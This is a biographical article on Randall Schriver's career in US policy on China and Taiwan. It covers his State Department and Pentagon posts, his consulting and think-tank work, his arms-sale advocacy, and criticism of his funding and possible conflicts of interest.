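# Randall Schriver: a career in US policy on China and Taiwan, from Navy intelligence to the Project 2049 Institute

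## From Navy intelligence to the State Department, 1989–2005

Randall G. Schriver is an American defence and foreign policy official who has worked on China and Taiwan since the 1990s. As of December 2026, he chairs the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of economic ties with China. His current term on the commission runs to 31 December 2027. He also chairs the board of the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, a think tank he co-founded as the Project 2049 Institute. The commission's *Hon. Randall Schriver, Chair, 2026 Report Cycle* also lists him as a partner at the firm Pacific Solutions, a lecturer in Stanford University's Washington programme and a board member of the US-Taiwan Business Council.

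The U.S. Department of Defense's *Randall G. Schriver* outlines his career up to 2018. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, lists the separate jobs he held in his first Pentagon years in its *Randall Schriver*. Later dates come from that source and the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Randall G. Schriver*.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | Navy intelligence officer, active duty |
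| Nine years after active duty | Navy Reserves |
| 1994–1998 | Office of the Secretary of Defense, working on China and Taiwan |
| Before 2001 | Independent consultant and think-tank fellow |
| March 2001 – early 2003 | Chief of staff and senior policy adviser to Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage |
| Early 2003 – spring 2005 | Deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific Affairs |
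| 2005–2017 | Founding partner, Armitage International |
| 2008–2017 | Co-founder, president and chief executive, Project 2049 Institute |
| 8 January 2018 – 31 December 2019 | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs |
| Since January 2020 | Chairman of the Project 2049 Institute, now the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security |
| Since January 2022 | Member of the commission; chair for its 2026 report cycle |

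Published dates for the two State Department posts conflict. Some timelines have him working for Armitage from January 2001 to December 2003 but also serving as deputy assistant secretary from January 2003. According to an older biography reproduced in SourceWatch's *Randy Schriver*, he joined the department in March 2001, when Armitage took office, and worked for him for two years. In *U.S.-Taiwan Relations, 2003*, Schriver (2003) spoke as deputy assistant secretary on 14 February 2003, so he cannot have stayed in the Armitage job until December. He still held the second post on 19 April 2005, when he briefed Taiwanese reporters on a story that the Taipei Times (2005) carried two days later. By mid-July, Taiwan's government was describing him as a former official. The usual date for his departure, May 2005, is consistent with this evidence.

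### Taiwan policy and the ranks of officials

The United States recognises the government in Beijing as the government of China, and acknowledges but does not endorse its claim to Taiwan. Under this one-China policy, Washington maintains extensive unofficial ties with Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 governs those ties and provides for selling Taiwan defensive arms. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2006) also count two 1982 texts as part of the policy, a joint communiqué with Beijing and the Six Assurances to Taiwan. One of the assurances was that Washington had set no date for ending arms sales.

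The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan. It keeps the capacity to "resist any resort to force" against the island, as James Kelly, the State Department's top official for East Asia, told Congress in testimony reported by The Washington Times (2004). That wording does not promise that the United States will use this capacity. Much of an official's work in this field is keeping such wording intact when reporters, legislators and the governments in Beijing and Taipei press for changes.

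The deputy secretary of state is the department's second-ranking official. An assistant secretary, whom the Senate must confirm, heads a regional bureau, and a deputy *assistant* secretary runs part of that bureau under the assistant secretary. When Schriver left the deputy secretary's office to become a deputy assistant secretary in 2003, he became responsible for specific countries and could speak publicly in his own role, but he worked under Kelly, who worked under Armitage and Secretary of State Colin Powell. He did not become an assistant secretary until 2018, at the Pentagon.

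### The Navy and the Pentagon, 1989–1998

Schriver comes from Oregon and has a history degree from Williams College and a master's degree from Harvard. He was an active-duty Navy intelligence officer from 1989 to 1991 and deployed for Desert Shield and Desert Storm, the American build-up and then war against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. He then spent nine years in the Navy Reserves. The U.S. Department of Defense says his reserve assignments included special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and attaché at the embassies in Beijing and Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. An attaché deals with the host country's armed forces and reports home on them. The department doesn't give dates or lengths for these assignments. Reservists often serve short tours, so the attaché work suggests early contact with the Chinese military but not necessarily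 long residence in China.

Schriver's civilian career began in 1994 on the policy staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to the Asan Institute, he was an assistant country director from 1995 to 1997 and then senior country director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia until 1998. The Pentagon describes him as the senior official responsible for the "day-to-day management" of relations with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and of military ties with Taiwan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission leaves out "day-to-day management", which makes the job sound larger than it was. A country director prepares visits, drafts papers and maintains contacts, within a policy set by the secretary and the president. Because Schriver became senior country director only in 1997, the description probably fits his last year or so better than all four years.

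According to the Congressional Research Service, China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the United States afterwards expanded its military ties with the island. Schriver's office would have handled much of the resulting work, though the decision to expand ties was up to more senior officials.

One product of the period survives in full. On 19 January 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed an agreement in Beijing on military safety at sea. Its nine articles, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), set up a routine for talking:

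- annual meetings of two or three days, which the two countries would host in turn, with an admiral or general at the head of each delegation;
- working groups of specialists, who would study agreed topics and report to the annual meeting;
- special meetings on particular concerns, if both sides agreed to hold one.

The suggested topics were practical, such as search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the nautical rules of the road. The agreement contained no rule on how close one side's aircraft could fly to the other's. It created no emergency line or penalty, and the parties were to consult each other on any dispute about its meaning. They were to keep details of the talks confidential but could release an agreed summary. Either party could withdraw on three months' notice.

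Schriver was senior country director at about the time of the signing, so the agreement fell within his desk's responsibilities and he very likely worked on it. How much he shaped it is unclear. Only Cohen and Chi signed it. The SMU Center for Presidential History's *Interview with Randy Schriver* (2015), an oral history that LaiYee Leong recorded at Southern Methodist University, has a reading list that includes the agreement, but this is not evidence that he negotiated any of the terms. A student intern compiled the list, which also includes events such as NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened after Schriver had left the Pentagon.

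### Armitage's chief of staff, 2001–2003

Before he joined the State Department, Schriver worked as an independent consultant and as a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Mr. Randall G. Schriver*. Armitage then made him chief of staff. In such an office, the chief of staff controls which papers and visitors reach the principal and makes sure decisions get back to the bureaus. Schriver was also senior policy adviser, so he could argue for his own views. Records of this kind of work rarely name the aide, which makes Schriver's role hard to identify, as in the two big China stories of his first weeks.

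On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed, and searchers never found its pilot. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. Joseph Prueher, then ambassador in Beijing, negotiated their release. He told The Wire China (2026) that the foreign ministry would not take his calls until about nine that Sunday evening, when it summoned him to hear five accusations. After two days of argument over who had hit whom, he said, he suggested to Powell that they drop the question of fault, and Powell agreed. The standoff ended with a letter of 11 April in which Prueher (2001) told Foreign Minister Tang that Americans were "very sorry for their loss".

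Armitage was in Washington, where he and Powell made the final decisions while other people did the hard work, a senior official told the Los Angeles Times (2001). Armitage also defended the flights in public, telling Jim Lehrer on PBS that the United States had every right to fly in international airspace and that, as far as he understood, stopping the flights was not negotiable. Schriver, Armitage's aide, had been in his job for at most five weeks. Prueher's account credits Powell, two defence attachés, the embassy's political counsellor James Moriarty and a visiting scholar, but does not mention Schriver. It also does not mention the 1998 consultation channel, which offered meetings by mutual consent and was of little use to Prueher when nobody would answer his calls.

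On 24 April 2001, President George W. Bush approved a large arms offer to Taiwan. The main items were four Kidd-class destroyers, eight diesel submarines and a dozen P-3C anti-submarine aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association. Bush put off a decision on destroyers with the Aegis combat radar system and turned down other requests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). He also ended the annual round of arms decisions and chose to consider requests as they came. A Pentagon delegation led by a deputy assistant secretary told Taiwanese officials about the offer, and the White House tied it in part to some 300 Chinese missiles facing the island, according to AP's *US says arms package influenced by China missiles* (2001).

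The president made the decision, and the Pentagon delivered the message. Any influence Schriver had on the package came through Armitage's advice, and outsiders cannot measure an aide's share in that advice. The offer was more than Taipei could readily absorb. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker observed in *Four Years of Commitment and Crisis* (2004) that American military support in these years sometimes exceeded what Taiwan's ruling party and armed forces were ready to accept.

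### Deputy assistant secretary, 2003–2005

From early 2003 Schriver spoke in his own name, and much of his visible work was testimony to Congress. His portfolio covered China, Taiwan, Mongolia, Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific Islands, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Randall G. Schriver* (2016). In *The Effects and Consequences of an Emerging China*, Schriver (2003) told senators that the administration had spent two years building "a candid, constructive, and cooperative relationship" with Beijing. A year later he argued at another Senate hearing that modern political rights were essential to Hong Kong's success (USINFO, *Political Rights Essential to Hong Kong's Success, Schriver Says*, 2004). Officials clear such statements with colleagues before delivering them, so they are better evidence of the policy he had to explain than of what he thought.

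The dispute over Taiwan's referendum shows more about Schriver, because he returned to it after leaving office. Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's president since 2000, came from the Democratic Progressive Party, long identified with independence. American policymakers feared him at first and then, Tucker wrote, found he could be pragmatic. That goodwill did not last. In August 2002 Chen surprised Washington by speaking of "one country on each side" of the Taiwan Strait, and before the presidential election of March 2004 he called for referendums and for a new constitution by 2008, as the Congressional Research Service (2004) recounts.

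Taiwanese reporters asked Schriver in 2003 what Washington thought of holding a referendum alongside that election. Writing in the Taipei Times (2007) four years later, he admitted to a "lengthy, rambling and convoluted answer" that he could have shortened to "it depends". What it depended on was how Washington could be "pro-Taiwan, but not anti-China", and how it could favour democracy without favouring independence. He sorted possible referendums accordingly:

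| Subject of the vote | Likely US response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A practical dispute that the legislature cannot settle, such as whether to build a fourth nuclear power plant | Support, even under pressure from Beijing | It improves government and gives voters practice in democracy |
| Independence or sovereignty itself | Opposition | Washington does not support independence |
| A symbolic question that changes no policy but touches on Taiwan's status | Probably discouragement, after internal argument | The costs to the United States outweigh the benefits |

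Schriver said he had set out this scheme in public several times in 2003. It was the closest he came in the episode to a contribution of his own, and it was useful because Taipei could use it to see in advance which questions would cause trouble. But it did not settle whether a given question was symbolic or practical, which depends on the wording and the reader. Schriver himself called the symbolic kind a Rorschach test for Washington's Asia specialists.

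Officials above Schriver soon took over the matter. On 22 November 2003 China's premier, Wen Jiabao, warned that his country would "pay any price" for the unity of the motherland. According to the Taiwanese journalist Wang Ming-yi, Moriarty, who had moved from the Beijing embassy to the White House staff, handed Chen a letter from Bush against the referendum plan on 1 December. American diplomats translated Wang's account of the unpleasant meeting in *cable 05TAIPEI203* (2005), published by WikiLeaks. On 9 December Bush, standing next to Wen in Washington, publicly opposed Chen's efforts to change the status quo. Critics accused Bush of siding with a belligerent Beijing. Schriver's known part was to explain the policy before and after these warnings.

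Chen went ahead with two softer questions. One asked voters whether Taiwan should buy more anti-missile weapons if China refused to withdraw its missiles and renounce force, and the other asked whether Taiwan should negotiate a "peace and stability" framework with Beijing. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's Missile Referendum* argued that the wording met Bush's concerns and should have been welcome in Washington.

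Schriver was cooler when he testified on 6 February 2004 to the commission that he now chairs. In *Chinese Military Modernization and Cross-Strait Relations, 2004*, Schriver (2004) supported referendums in principle but remarked that they usually come from the bottom rather than from the top. He repeated Armitage's observation that countries generally hold them on difficult and divisive issues, and that Chen's questions were neither. He said that the United States endorsed no particular wording, and that both sides should reflect on what Bush had told them on 9 December, that the United States did not support independence and opposed unilateral changes by either side. "We can't get much clearer than that," he added. He also criticised Beijing, calling its missile deployments opposite Taiwan inherently destabilising.

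Five days later Powell told a House committee, "If they choose to have a referendum, they can have a referendum." The Taipei Times' *Powell approves of referendum* (2004) took this as a retreat from the tough line. The two statements are compatible, since both men accepted Taiwan's right to hold the vote. The difference in tone reflects their ranks, with Schriver repeating the president's formula and Powell, the secretary of state, relaxing it. Chen won re-election on 20 March, but the referendum, as Schriver's later article implies, drew fewer than half of the voters.

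The dispute resumed in 2007, when Taiwan's government proposed a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name "Taiwan". Schriver, by then a private consultant, classed it as symbolic because China's veto made the result irrelevant. But he advised Washington not to oppose it outright. He argued that American officials should steer Taipei towards practical questions and tell Beijing that an expression of public sentiment was "hardly casus belli". When Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice did oppose the vote, shortly before the March 2008 election, he told reporters in Taiwan that she had picked the wrong time and place, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

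Schriver's underlying analysis changed little between 2004 and 2008. In both years he thought symbolic votes were a bad idea. In 2008 he objected to a public American intervention, although in 2004 he had defended Bush's rebuke in the middle of another Taiwanese campaign. He could not have criticised that rebuke while working for the administration that issued it, and it remains unclear how he felt about it at the time.

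Schriver showed personal initiative more clearly in his last months in the job. In March 2005 China adopted an anti-secession law aimed at Taiwan. Chen later said that Schriver was the first important American official to oppose it before the press. Chen was thanking a guest at the time, but the position is on record. Schriver (2005), in *Hearing on Peoples's Republic of China (PRC) Anti-Secession Legislation*, told a House committee on 6 April that the administration had been "very clear" since China first floated the law in December. Later that month, as leaders of Taiwan's opposition prepared to visit Beijing, he told Taiwanese reporters that China's leaders would ultimately have to talk to the island's elected government.

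Taiwan decorated Schriver on 12 July 2005, after he had left the State Department. *President Chen Confers the Order of Brilliant Star with Violet Grand Cordon* (2005), the record of the ceremony from Taiwan's Office of the President, names that order in both its title and the formal citation. Biographies from the U.S. Department of Defense, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security instead name the Order of the Propitious Clouds and say he received it while at the State Department. The Office of the President is the better authority because it gave the medal, and the near-identical wording of the biographies suggests that one copied another. He could have received both orders, but none of the three biographies lists two.

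At the ceremony Schriver also said that, while in office, he had helped in a small way with a stopover by Chen in the United States, during which Chen received a human rights award. The previous day, according to a Taiwanese editorial in a US diplomatic cable that Scoop published, Schriver had called on the opposition leader Lien Chan to convey Washington's concern about the stalled arms deal, much of which dated to Bush's offer of April 2001.

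## Armitage International and the Project 2049 Institute

For most of the years between his State Department and Pentagon posts, Schriver was both a partner in a consulting firm and the head of a think tank. He also worked on two Republican presidential campaigns. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, he advised John McCain in 2008 and was Jon Huntsman's foreign policy director in 2011–12.

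### Armitage International

Richard Armitage, Schriver's former boss, founded Armitage International. It incorporated in March 2005 with five founding partners, and Schriver joined in May. Kara Bue, another founding partner, was a former corporate lawyer. According to the firm's *Kara L. Bue*, she had been Armitage's special assistant for South Asia and then a deputy assistant secretary of state, managing programmes that included government-to-government arms sales.

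Armitage International sold advice on business development, strategy and "problem solving". Its *About Us* lists "advocacy and trouble-shooting" in foreign markets and counsel to foreign clients on operating in the United States. It also presents the partners' experience and contacts from public service as part of what clients buy.

A consulting firm, unlike a lobbying firm, does not have to disclose its clients, as Cassano (2018), in *Pentagon's Top Official For East Asia Led Think Tank Funded By Defense*, pointed out on the investigative site Sludge. Part of the list became public only because Schriver needed Senate confirmation. Nominees must name every client whom they served personally and who paid more than $5,000 in a year. Schriver (2017), in *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, named thirteen:

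- the American defence contractors Boeing, Raytheon International and DynCorp International;
- the Embassy of Japan and two Japanese public bodies, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the trade agency JETRO;
- six Japanese companies, namely JR Central, Japex, Mitsubishi Corporation, NEC, Taisei and Toshiba;
- Garena/Sea, a company in Singapore.

Schriver described each job only as "consulting services". None of the thirteen clients is Taiwanese, though his partners may have had Taiwanese clients, and he may have had some in earlier years. Armitage International was his main source of income. His partnership share in the period covered by the form was $474,136, about three times the $151,900 that the Project 2049 Institute paid him.

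### The Project 2049 Institute

Schriver and Mark Stokes, a retired US Air Force lieutenant colonel, launched the Project 2049 Institute in Arlington, Virginia, in 2008. Schriver became its president and chief executive that February. The name refers to the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. Cassano wrote that by that year China "purportedly plans to supplant the U.S." as the only superpower. Some specialists do not accept that China has such a plan. Cassano cited the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who argued that the American and Chinese security establishments could each mistake the other's precautions for aggression.

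The founders wanted to offer "alternative views" of Asia's future security, according to the Project 2049 Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2019. They specialised in open-source research, using publicly available Chinese-language material. The institute's *About Us* describes using such material to catalogue the capabilities of the PLA and the defence industry, and to map the party's propaganda, external affairs and political warfare organisations. Other researchers can check this kind of work, unlike classified intelligence. Open-source research is better suited to establishing how a Chinese organisation is built than what China's leaders intend to do with it.

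The institute was small, with four employees and revenue of about $1.02 million in 2019. That year it spent $343,091 on research into China's nuclear warhead programme, reconnaissance network, missile defences, maritime strike forces and cyber operations. It spent about twice as much, $712,847, on trips, exchanges, visiting fellows and conferences. Its fellows have included a retired Taiwanese admiral who commanded a submarine during the 1996 missile crisis, according to the Project 2049 Institute.

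Cassano's article scrutinised two of the institute's studies. The first, from 2015, warned about China's growing navy and its new long-range anti-ship ballistic missiles. Its sources included an article by Bill Gertz, a Washington Free Beacon reporter who had attended at least one of the institute's events. Gertz later explained that China had unveiled two missiles whose warheads could manoeuvre on the way down, and had set up the sensors and satellites they need to hit a moving ship such as an aircraft carrier.

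The second study, from 2018, argued that China was preparing a "short, sharp war" to seize the Senkakus, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that both Japan and China claim. It recommended joint US-Japanese exercises near the islands, an American THAAD missile defence system in Japan, and a permanent Japanese presence on the islands. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT who studies China's territorial disputes, told Cassano that occupying the islands would itself "initiate a crisis". He wrote that China had lived with many unresolved disputes for long periods, and that he saw no urgency on its part to settle this one by force. Fravel was objecting to the study's reading of Chinese intentions, the subject on which open sources are weakest. Schriver had left for the Pentagon by the time Cassano described the study as one of the institute's most recent, and the article does not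 connect him with its recommendations.

### Schriver's case for arming Taiwan

Schriver's own contribution in these years was mostly advocacy. On 16 June 2011 he testified at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, published as *Why Taiwan Matters* (2011). All four expert witnesses urged President Barack Obama to provide Taiwan with F-16C/D fighters, according to *Let Taiwan choose its own way in the future* (2011). Schriver asked the administration to be bolder, arguing from past experience that the United States could weather China's retaliation for arms sales.

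He developed the argument in April 2014 at a Senate hearing on the 35th anniversary of the Taiwan Relations Act. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-458*, also has his clearest statement about the arms offer of 2001. "I was part of the decisionmaking in 2001," he told the senators, referring to the commitment to help Taiwan acquire submarines. He did not say how large a part. Thirteen years later, he complained, there was "no program to speak of". He suggested two ways to revive it:

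- The administration could send Congress the formal notification for a submarine design programme, which had been frozen for more than five years.
- It could instead set out clearly how American companies might help Taiwan build its own submarines.

Schriver wanted notifications to Congress of arms sales to Taiwan to be frequent and routine. The law requires them for large sales, and he valued them as visible signs of American support as well as for the weapons. More than two and a half years had passed since the last one, the longest gap since the Taiwan Relations Act became law. He feared that long gaps would encourage Beijing to think it could impose a settlement. He also called for a cabinet secretary to visit Taiwan. The Clinton administration had sent three in eight years, he noted, while the Obama administration and the Bush administration, in which he had served, had sent none.

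Abraham Denmark of the National Bureau of Asian Research, the other expert on the panel, disagreed in part. He attributed the gap largely to the size of the earlier packages, noting that the administration had notified Congress of more than $12 billion in arms and services since 2009. He also considered regular meetings between senior officials more important than a single cabinet visit. His figures are stronger evidence against the charge of neglect than against Schriver's point about signals, because a large package in 2010 does little to reassure anyone in 2014.

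Schriver's forecast of China's response was the weaker part of his case. He called past reactions to arms sales "consistent, quite predictable and quite manageable", and concluded that Washington could go ahead. But he also told the senators that the PLA's power was growing quickly. A stronger China might have more ways to retaliate, so its past restraint might not continue.

At the same hearing he urged Washington to stay neutral in Taiwan's 2016 election, and he repeated the advice the next month in remarks carried by the Taipei Times. He was alluding to an episode before the 2012 vote, when a "senior US official" reportedly told the Financial Times of "distinct doubts" about whether the opposition candidate, Tsai Ing-wen, could keep relations with China stable. In 2008 he had made the same objection to Condoleezza Rice's public intervention.

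Tsai won in 2016, and that February Schriver turned to economics in testimony before a House committee. In *Testimony of Randall G. Schriver*, Schriver (2016) recommended bringing Taiwan into the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement among twelve countries, or negotiating a bilateral free trade agreement if that stalled. He wanted Taiwan to depend less on China's market so that it would be harder to coerce. He cited, as one sign of pressure, a plan by the Chinese company Tsinghua Unigroup to buy large stakes in two Taiwanese chip firms.

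Schriver's most distinctive proposal in that testimony was to make more weapons in Taiwan with American help. He argued that this would create local jobs and technology, and so build support for a larger defence budget. Taiwan caps deficit spending by law, so more money for the armed forces means less for schools or welfare, and voters resist. His argument is plausible, but he did not estimate how many jobs the work would create or how far voters' views would shift. He asked Washington to consider export licences for Taiwan's submarine programme and to approve an early arms package that included modern fighters.

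### Funding and conflicts of interest

Schriver listed his titles at both the firm and the institute on the first page of his 2016 testimony. The firm's defence clients stood to gain from more arms sales in Asia, and Taiwan's government was paying the institute. Critics have asked whether someone in that position can give disinterested advice.

House rules require outside witnesses to disclose related payments from foreign governments. When he testified for the institute, Stokes (2018) listed Taiwanese grants and an American subcontract in his *"Truth in Testimony" Disclosure Form*. Cassano traced Japanese foundation money through tax records and reported the names of corporate funders. The institute had begun to publish those names in May 2018, after a decade of saying little about its funding. Grantable's *Project 2049 Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, covers later American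 grants.

| Funder | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's representative office in Washington | $150,000 a year | Current in April 2018 | Research and programmes on Asian security |
| Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense | $129,400 | 2016 and 2017 | Executive education programme |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, through RAND | $50,000 | Between 2013 and April 2018 | Analysis of Taiwan's reserve force |
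| Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA | $510,000 | April 2013 – March 2015 | Not published |
| Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, BAE | Not published | Listed in 2018 | Not published |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $1,106,940 | 2020–2024 | Eight grants |

The annual grant from Taiwan's office equalled about 8 per cent of the institute's 2018 revenue of $1.88 million. The money mattered to a staff of four, though the institute could have survived without it. The sums are small by Washington standards. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, counted $20.8 million that foreign governments had given to the Atlantic Council alone since 2019.

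Critics have raised concerns about these ties. William Hartung, who studied the arms trade at the Center for International Policy, told Cassano that Schriver had "obvious conflicts-of-interest" and was ill-equipped to weigh arms deals without bias. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project argued that companies can fund a think tank to do what a registered lobbyist would otherwise do. Cassano added that the institute and Armitage International shared an address and some staff, that Armitage had recently become the institute's chairman, and that many of its funders were also the firm's clients. Schriver worked twenty hours a week for the institute, according to its tax records.

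The claim about shared clients is hard to confirm. The Embassy of Japan is the only one of the funders Cassano named that also appears among the thirteen clients on Schriver's form. Both lists are incomplete, so the true overlap may be larger. Cassano also noted that the embassy gave more than $465,000 to Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA in 2015 and 2016. Most or all of that money arrived after the foundation's reported grants to the institute, so it is poor evidence that Japan was paying the institute through the foundation.

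When Schriver moved to the Pentagon, the administration's ethics rules barred him for two years from matters involving former clients. On the day he was confirmed, the White House counsel gave him a waiver that covered Japan but not Raytheon. In March 2018 the State Department approved a $45 million sale to Japan of Phalanx, a Raytheon gun system that defends ships against missiles. Cassano wrote that Schriver could have broken the rules if he took part in the decision, but produced no evidence that he did. The Pentagon did not answer questions about Schriver's role.

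Armitage did not respond to Cassano's questions either. The institute says publicly that its views are its own and do not officially represent those of its contributors. Taiwan's representative office, TECRO, gave a fuller defence in reply to an article in The American Prospect. The article criticised five larger think tanks for disclosing Taiwan's money in annual reports or on obscure web pages but not in their papers about Taiwan. TECRO said, "We do not influence what experts publish", and added that it does not choose whom to fund based on what they write.

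Schriver's history supports part of that defence. He was working on arms for Taiwan in 2001, seven years before the institute existed, and when he argued for submarines in 2014 he was demanding that Washington keep a promise from that time. The grants do not explain why he held these views, but they may have helped him spread them by paying for staff, events and a title under which to testify. Disclosing funding when work is published would let readers judge this, but disclosure is unreliable even in Congress. Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues at the Investigative Reporting Workshop found that nearly 17 per cent of House witness forms from 2015 to 2018 had no question about foreign funding.

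### A new name and a wider programme

Schriver returned to the institute as chairman of the board in January 2020, after two years at the Pentagon. In 2022 the institute launched the China Economic & Strategy Initiative, which he chairs, to help policymakers plan for economic competition with China, according to the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Who we are*.

The Project 2049 Institute became the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security on 30 April 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security* (2025), cited the region's growing complexity and a widening range of research. In the institute's *The Evolution of the Project 2049 Institute* (2025), the leadership wrote that the old institute had "succeeded" in drawing attention to the threat from China, and that the new one would work on how to win the competition. The programme on China, Taiwan and the PLA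 keeps the old name, and three other programmes cover allies, economic security, and defence and technology. Expenses exceeded revenue in 2024, at $1.1 million against $838,000, according to Lucido Data's *Project 2049 Institute*.

Its recent work depends less on Chinese documents. For a study of nuclear escalation, the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and Taiwan's Prospect Foundation brought together security practitioners from Japan, the United States and Taiwan for a tabletop exercise about an imagined crisis in 2028, in which China stepped up pressure short of war and made nuclear threats. Such an exercise can reveal misunderstandings between allies, but it cannot predict what Beijing would do. Other studies have examined Australia's part in nuclear deterrence, South Korea's space industry and the reform of American foreign aid. Researchers on the aid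 study tested several models in interviews with Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning experts and concluded that a bipartisan approach was feasible.

The institute's work on technology has focused on military hardware, space and supply chains, and none of these studies is mainly about artificial intelligence. Schriver has discussed the gap in drone manufacturing on the Japanese broadcaster NHK.

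Accounts of his current role at Pacific Solutions differ slightly. Freedom House's *The Honorable Randall G. Schriver* calls him a strategic adviser, not a partner. He began teaching US foreign policy in Stanford's Washington programme in September 2003, while still at the State Department, and taught the course every autumn and spring for fourteen years before he joined the Pentagon. He first joined the board of the US-Taiwan Business Council in December 2009. The council runs an annual conference for the defence industry, and its president, Rupert Hammond-Chambers, also sat on the Project 2049 Institute's board.

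## Assistant Secretary of Defense, 2018–2019

In the Trump administration, Schriver became head of the Pentagon office where he had started his civilian career in 1994. He was now officially responsible for many of the policies he had argued for from outside government, though he worked under an under secretary, the defence secretary and the president.

### The nomination

The Senate Armed Services Committee held his nomination hearing on 16 November 2017. John McCain, whose 2008 presidential campaign Schriver had advised, chaired it. In his *Opening Statement*, Schriver (2017) put support for American troops in Afghanistan and the threat from North Korea first among his immediate tasks. China came next, as the source of "the most consequential security challenges of my generation". He promised to prioritize investment in security partners, naming Taiwan and Singapore. He also said he believed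 Taiwan could "hopefully defeat a Chinese invasion", according to the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper.

His written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Randall Schriver* (2017) run to 21 pages and are mostly cautious. Many begin with "I understand" or "if confirmed". When the committee asked whether the United States should ratify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, he wrote that free passage was essential but did not say yes or no. He was more direct about China. In an answer he labelled his personal view, he wrote that American interests required preventing "an illiberal power such as China" from becoming strong enough to set the rules in Asia. He also wanted Beijing to face consequences for "bad behavior".

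On Taiwan he made three specific suggestions:

- Washington should make arms sales more predictable by encouraging Taipei to submit formal requests and then answering them promptly.
- The two defence establishments should have more senior contact, and American forces should offer more training. Taiwan already made good sea mines and small, mobile anti-ship missiles, and Americans could help with the tactics for using them.
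- US Navy ships should visit Taiwanese ports, and Taiwanese ships should visit American ones.

The last proposal, for US Navy ships to visit Taiwan, was the boldest. Schriver pointed out that American military aircraft occasionally landed in Taiwan and that active-duty personnel were already posted there. He argued that because Washington defines its own one-China policy, it could decide that the policy allowed ship visits too. The visits would give sailors rest, allow minor repairs, familiarise crews with ports they might need in "a known contingency", and help to deter China.

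Schriver's answer dealt with the legal and diplomatic objection better than with the practical one. Washington can define its policy as it likes, but he did not discuss how Beijing might respond. He did say that he would listen to counter-arguments inside the department. He wanted American warships to make port calls in Taiwan, but none did during his term.

The Senate confirmed Schriver by voice vote, without opposition, on 20 December 2017 (Air Force Times, 2017). *Randall Schriver, Pentagon's Top Asia Official, Resigns Post*, a Radio Free Asia report by Cheng and Eckert, dates his swearing-in to 8 January 2018, and his official biographies give the same date. However, a list of officials by the Pentagon's historians (Department of Defense, 2026) starts his term on 29 December 2017. He may have been formally appointed before the new year and sworn in at a ceremony afterwards, but neither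 the report nor the list explains the gap.

### What the office does

The assistant secretary is the Pentagon's principal adviser on defence policy in the region, and drafts regional strategy, oversees how the department carries out policies the secretary has approved, manages relations with foreign defence ministries, and represents the Pentagon in talks with other agencies. The office also oversees arms sales and other military cooperation there. In Schriver's time the region included Afghanistan, Pakistan and India, so China and Taiwan were only part of the work. He led nearly one hundred people, according to a biography from the U.S. House of Representatives.

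Schriver reported to John Rood, the under secretary for policy, who took office on 3 January 2018. The department had three successive heads during this period: James Mattis, Patrick Shanahan (acting) and Mark Esper. In February 2019, at the request of Rood's office, the department changed the name of Schriver's post from "Asian and Pacific" to "Indo-Pacific" Security Affairs, to match the administration's slogan of a "free and open Indo-Pacific". The new name was adopted slowly, and Schriver's own Senate testimony that October still carried the old title.

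### The Indo-Pacific Strategy Report

On 1 June 2019 the Pentagon published its *Indo-Pacific Strategy Report* to coincide with the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. Shanahan signed the foreword. The report set out three lines of work. "Preparedness" meant placing forces in the region that could fight from the first day of a war. "Partnerships" meant strengthening alliances and finding new partners. A "networked region" meant connecting those partners with one another as well as with Washington.

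The Pentagon called China a "revisionist power" that wanted dominance in the region soon and "global preeminence in the long-term". It accused Beijing of breaking Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge not to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China had since placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. It also accused China of coercing its neighbours through small steps short of war, and of using debt to gain influence. Its main example was Sri Lanka, which was short of cash when it gave a Chinese state company operational control of Hambantota port for 99 years. The Pentagon still accepted Chinese investment that respected sovereignty and the law, and it wanted military talks to reduce the risk of accidents.

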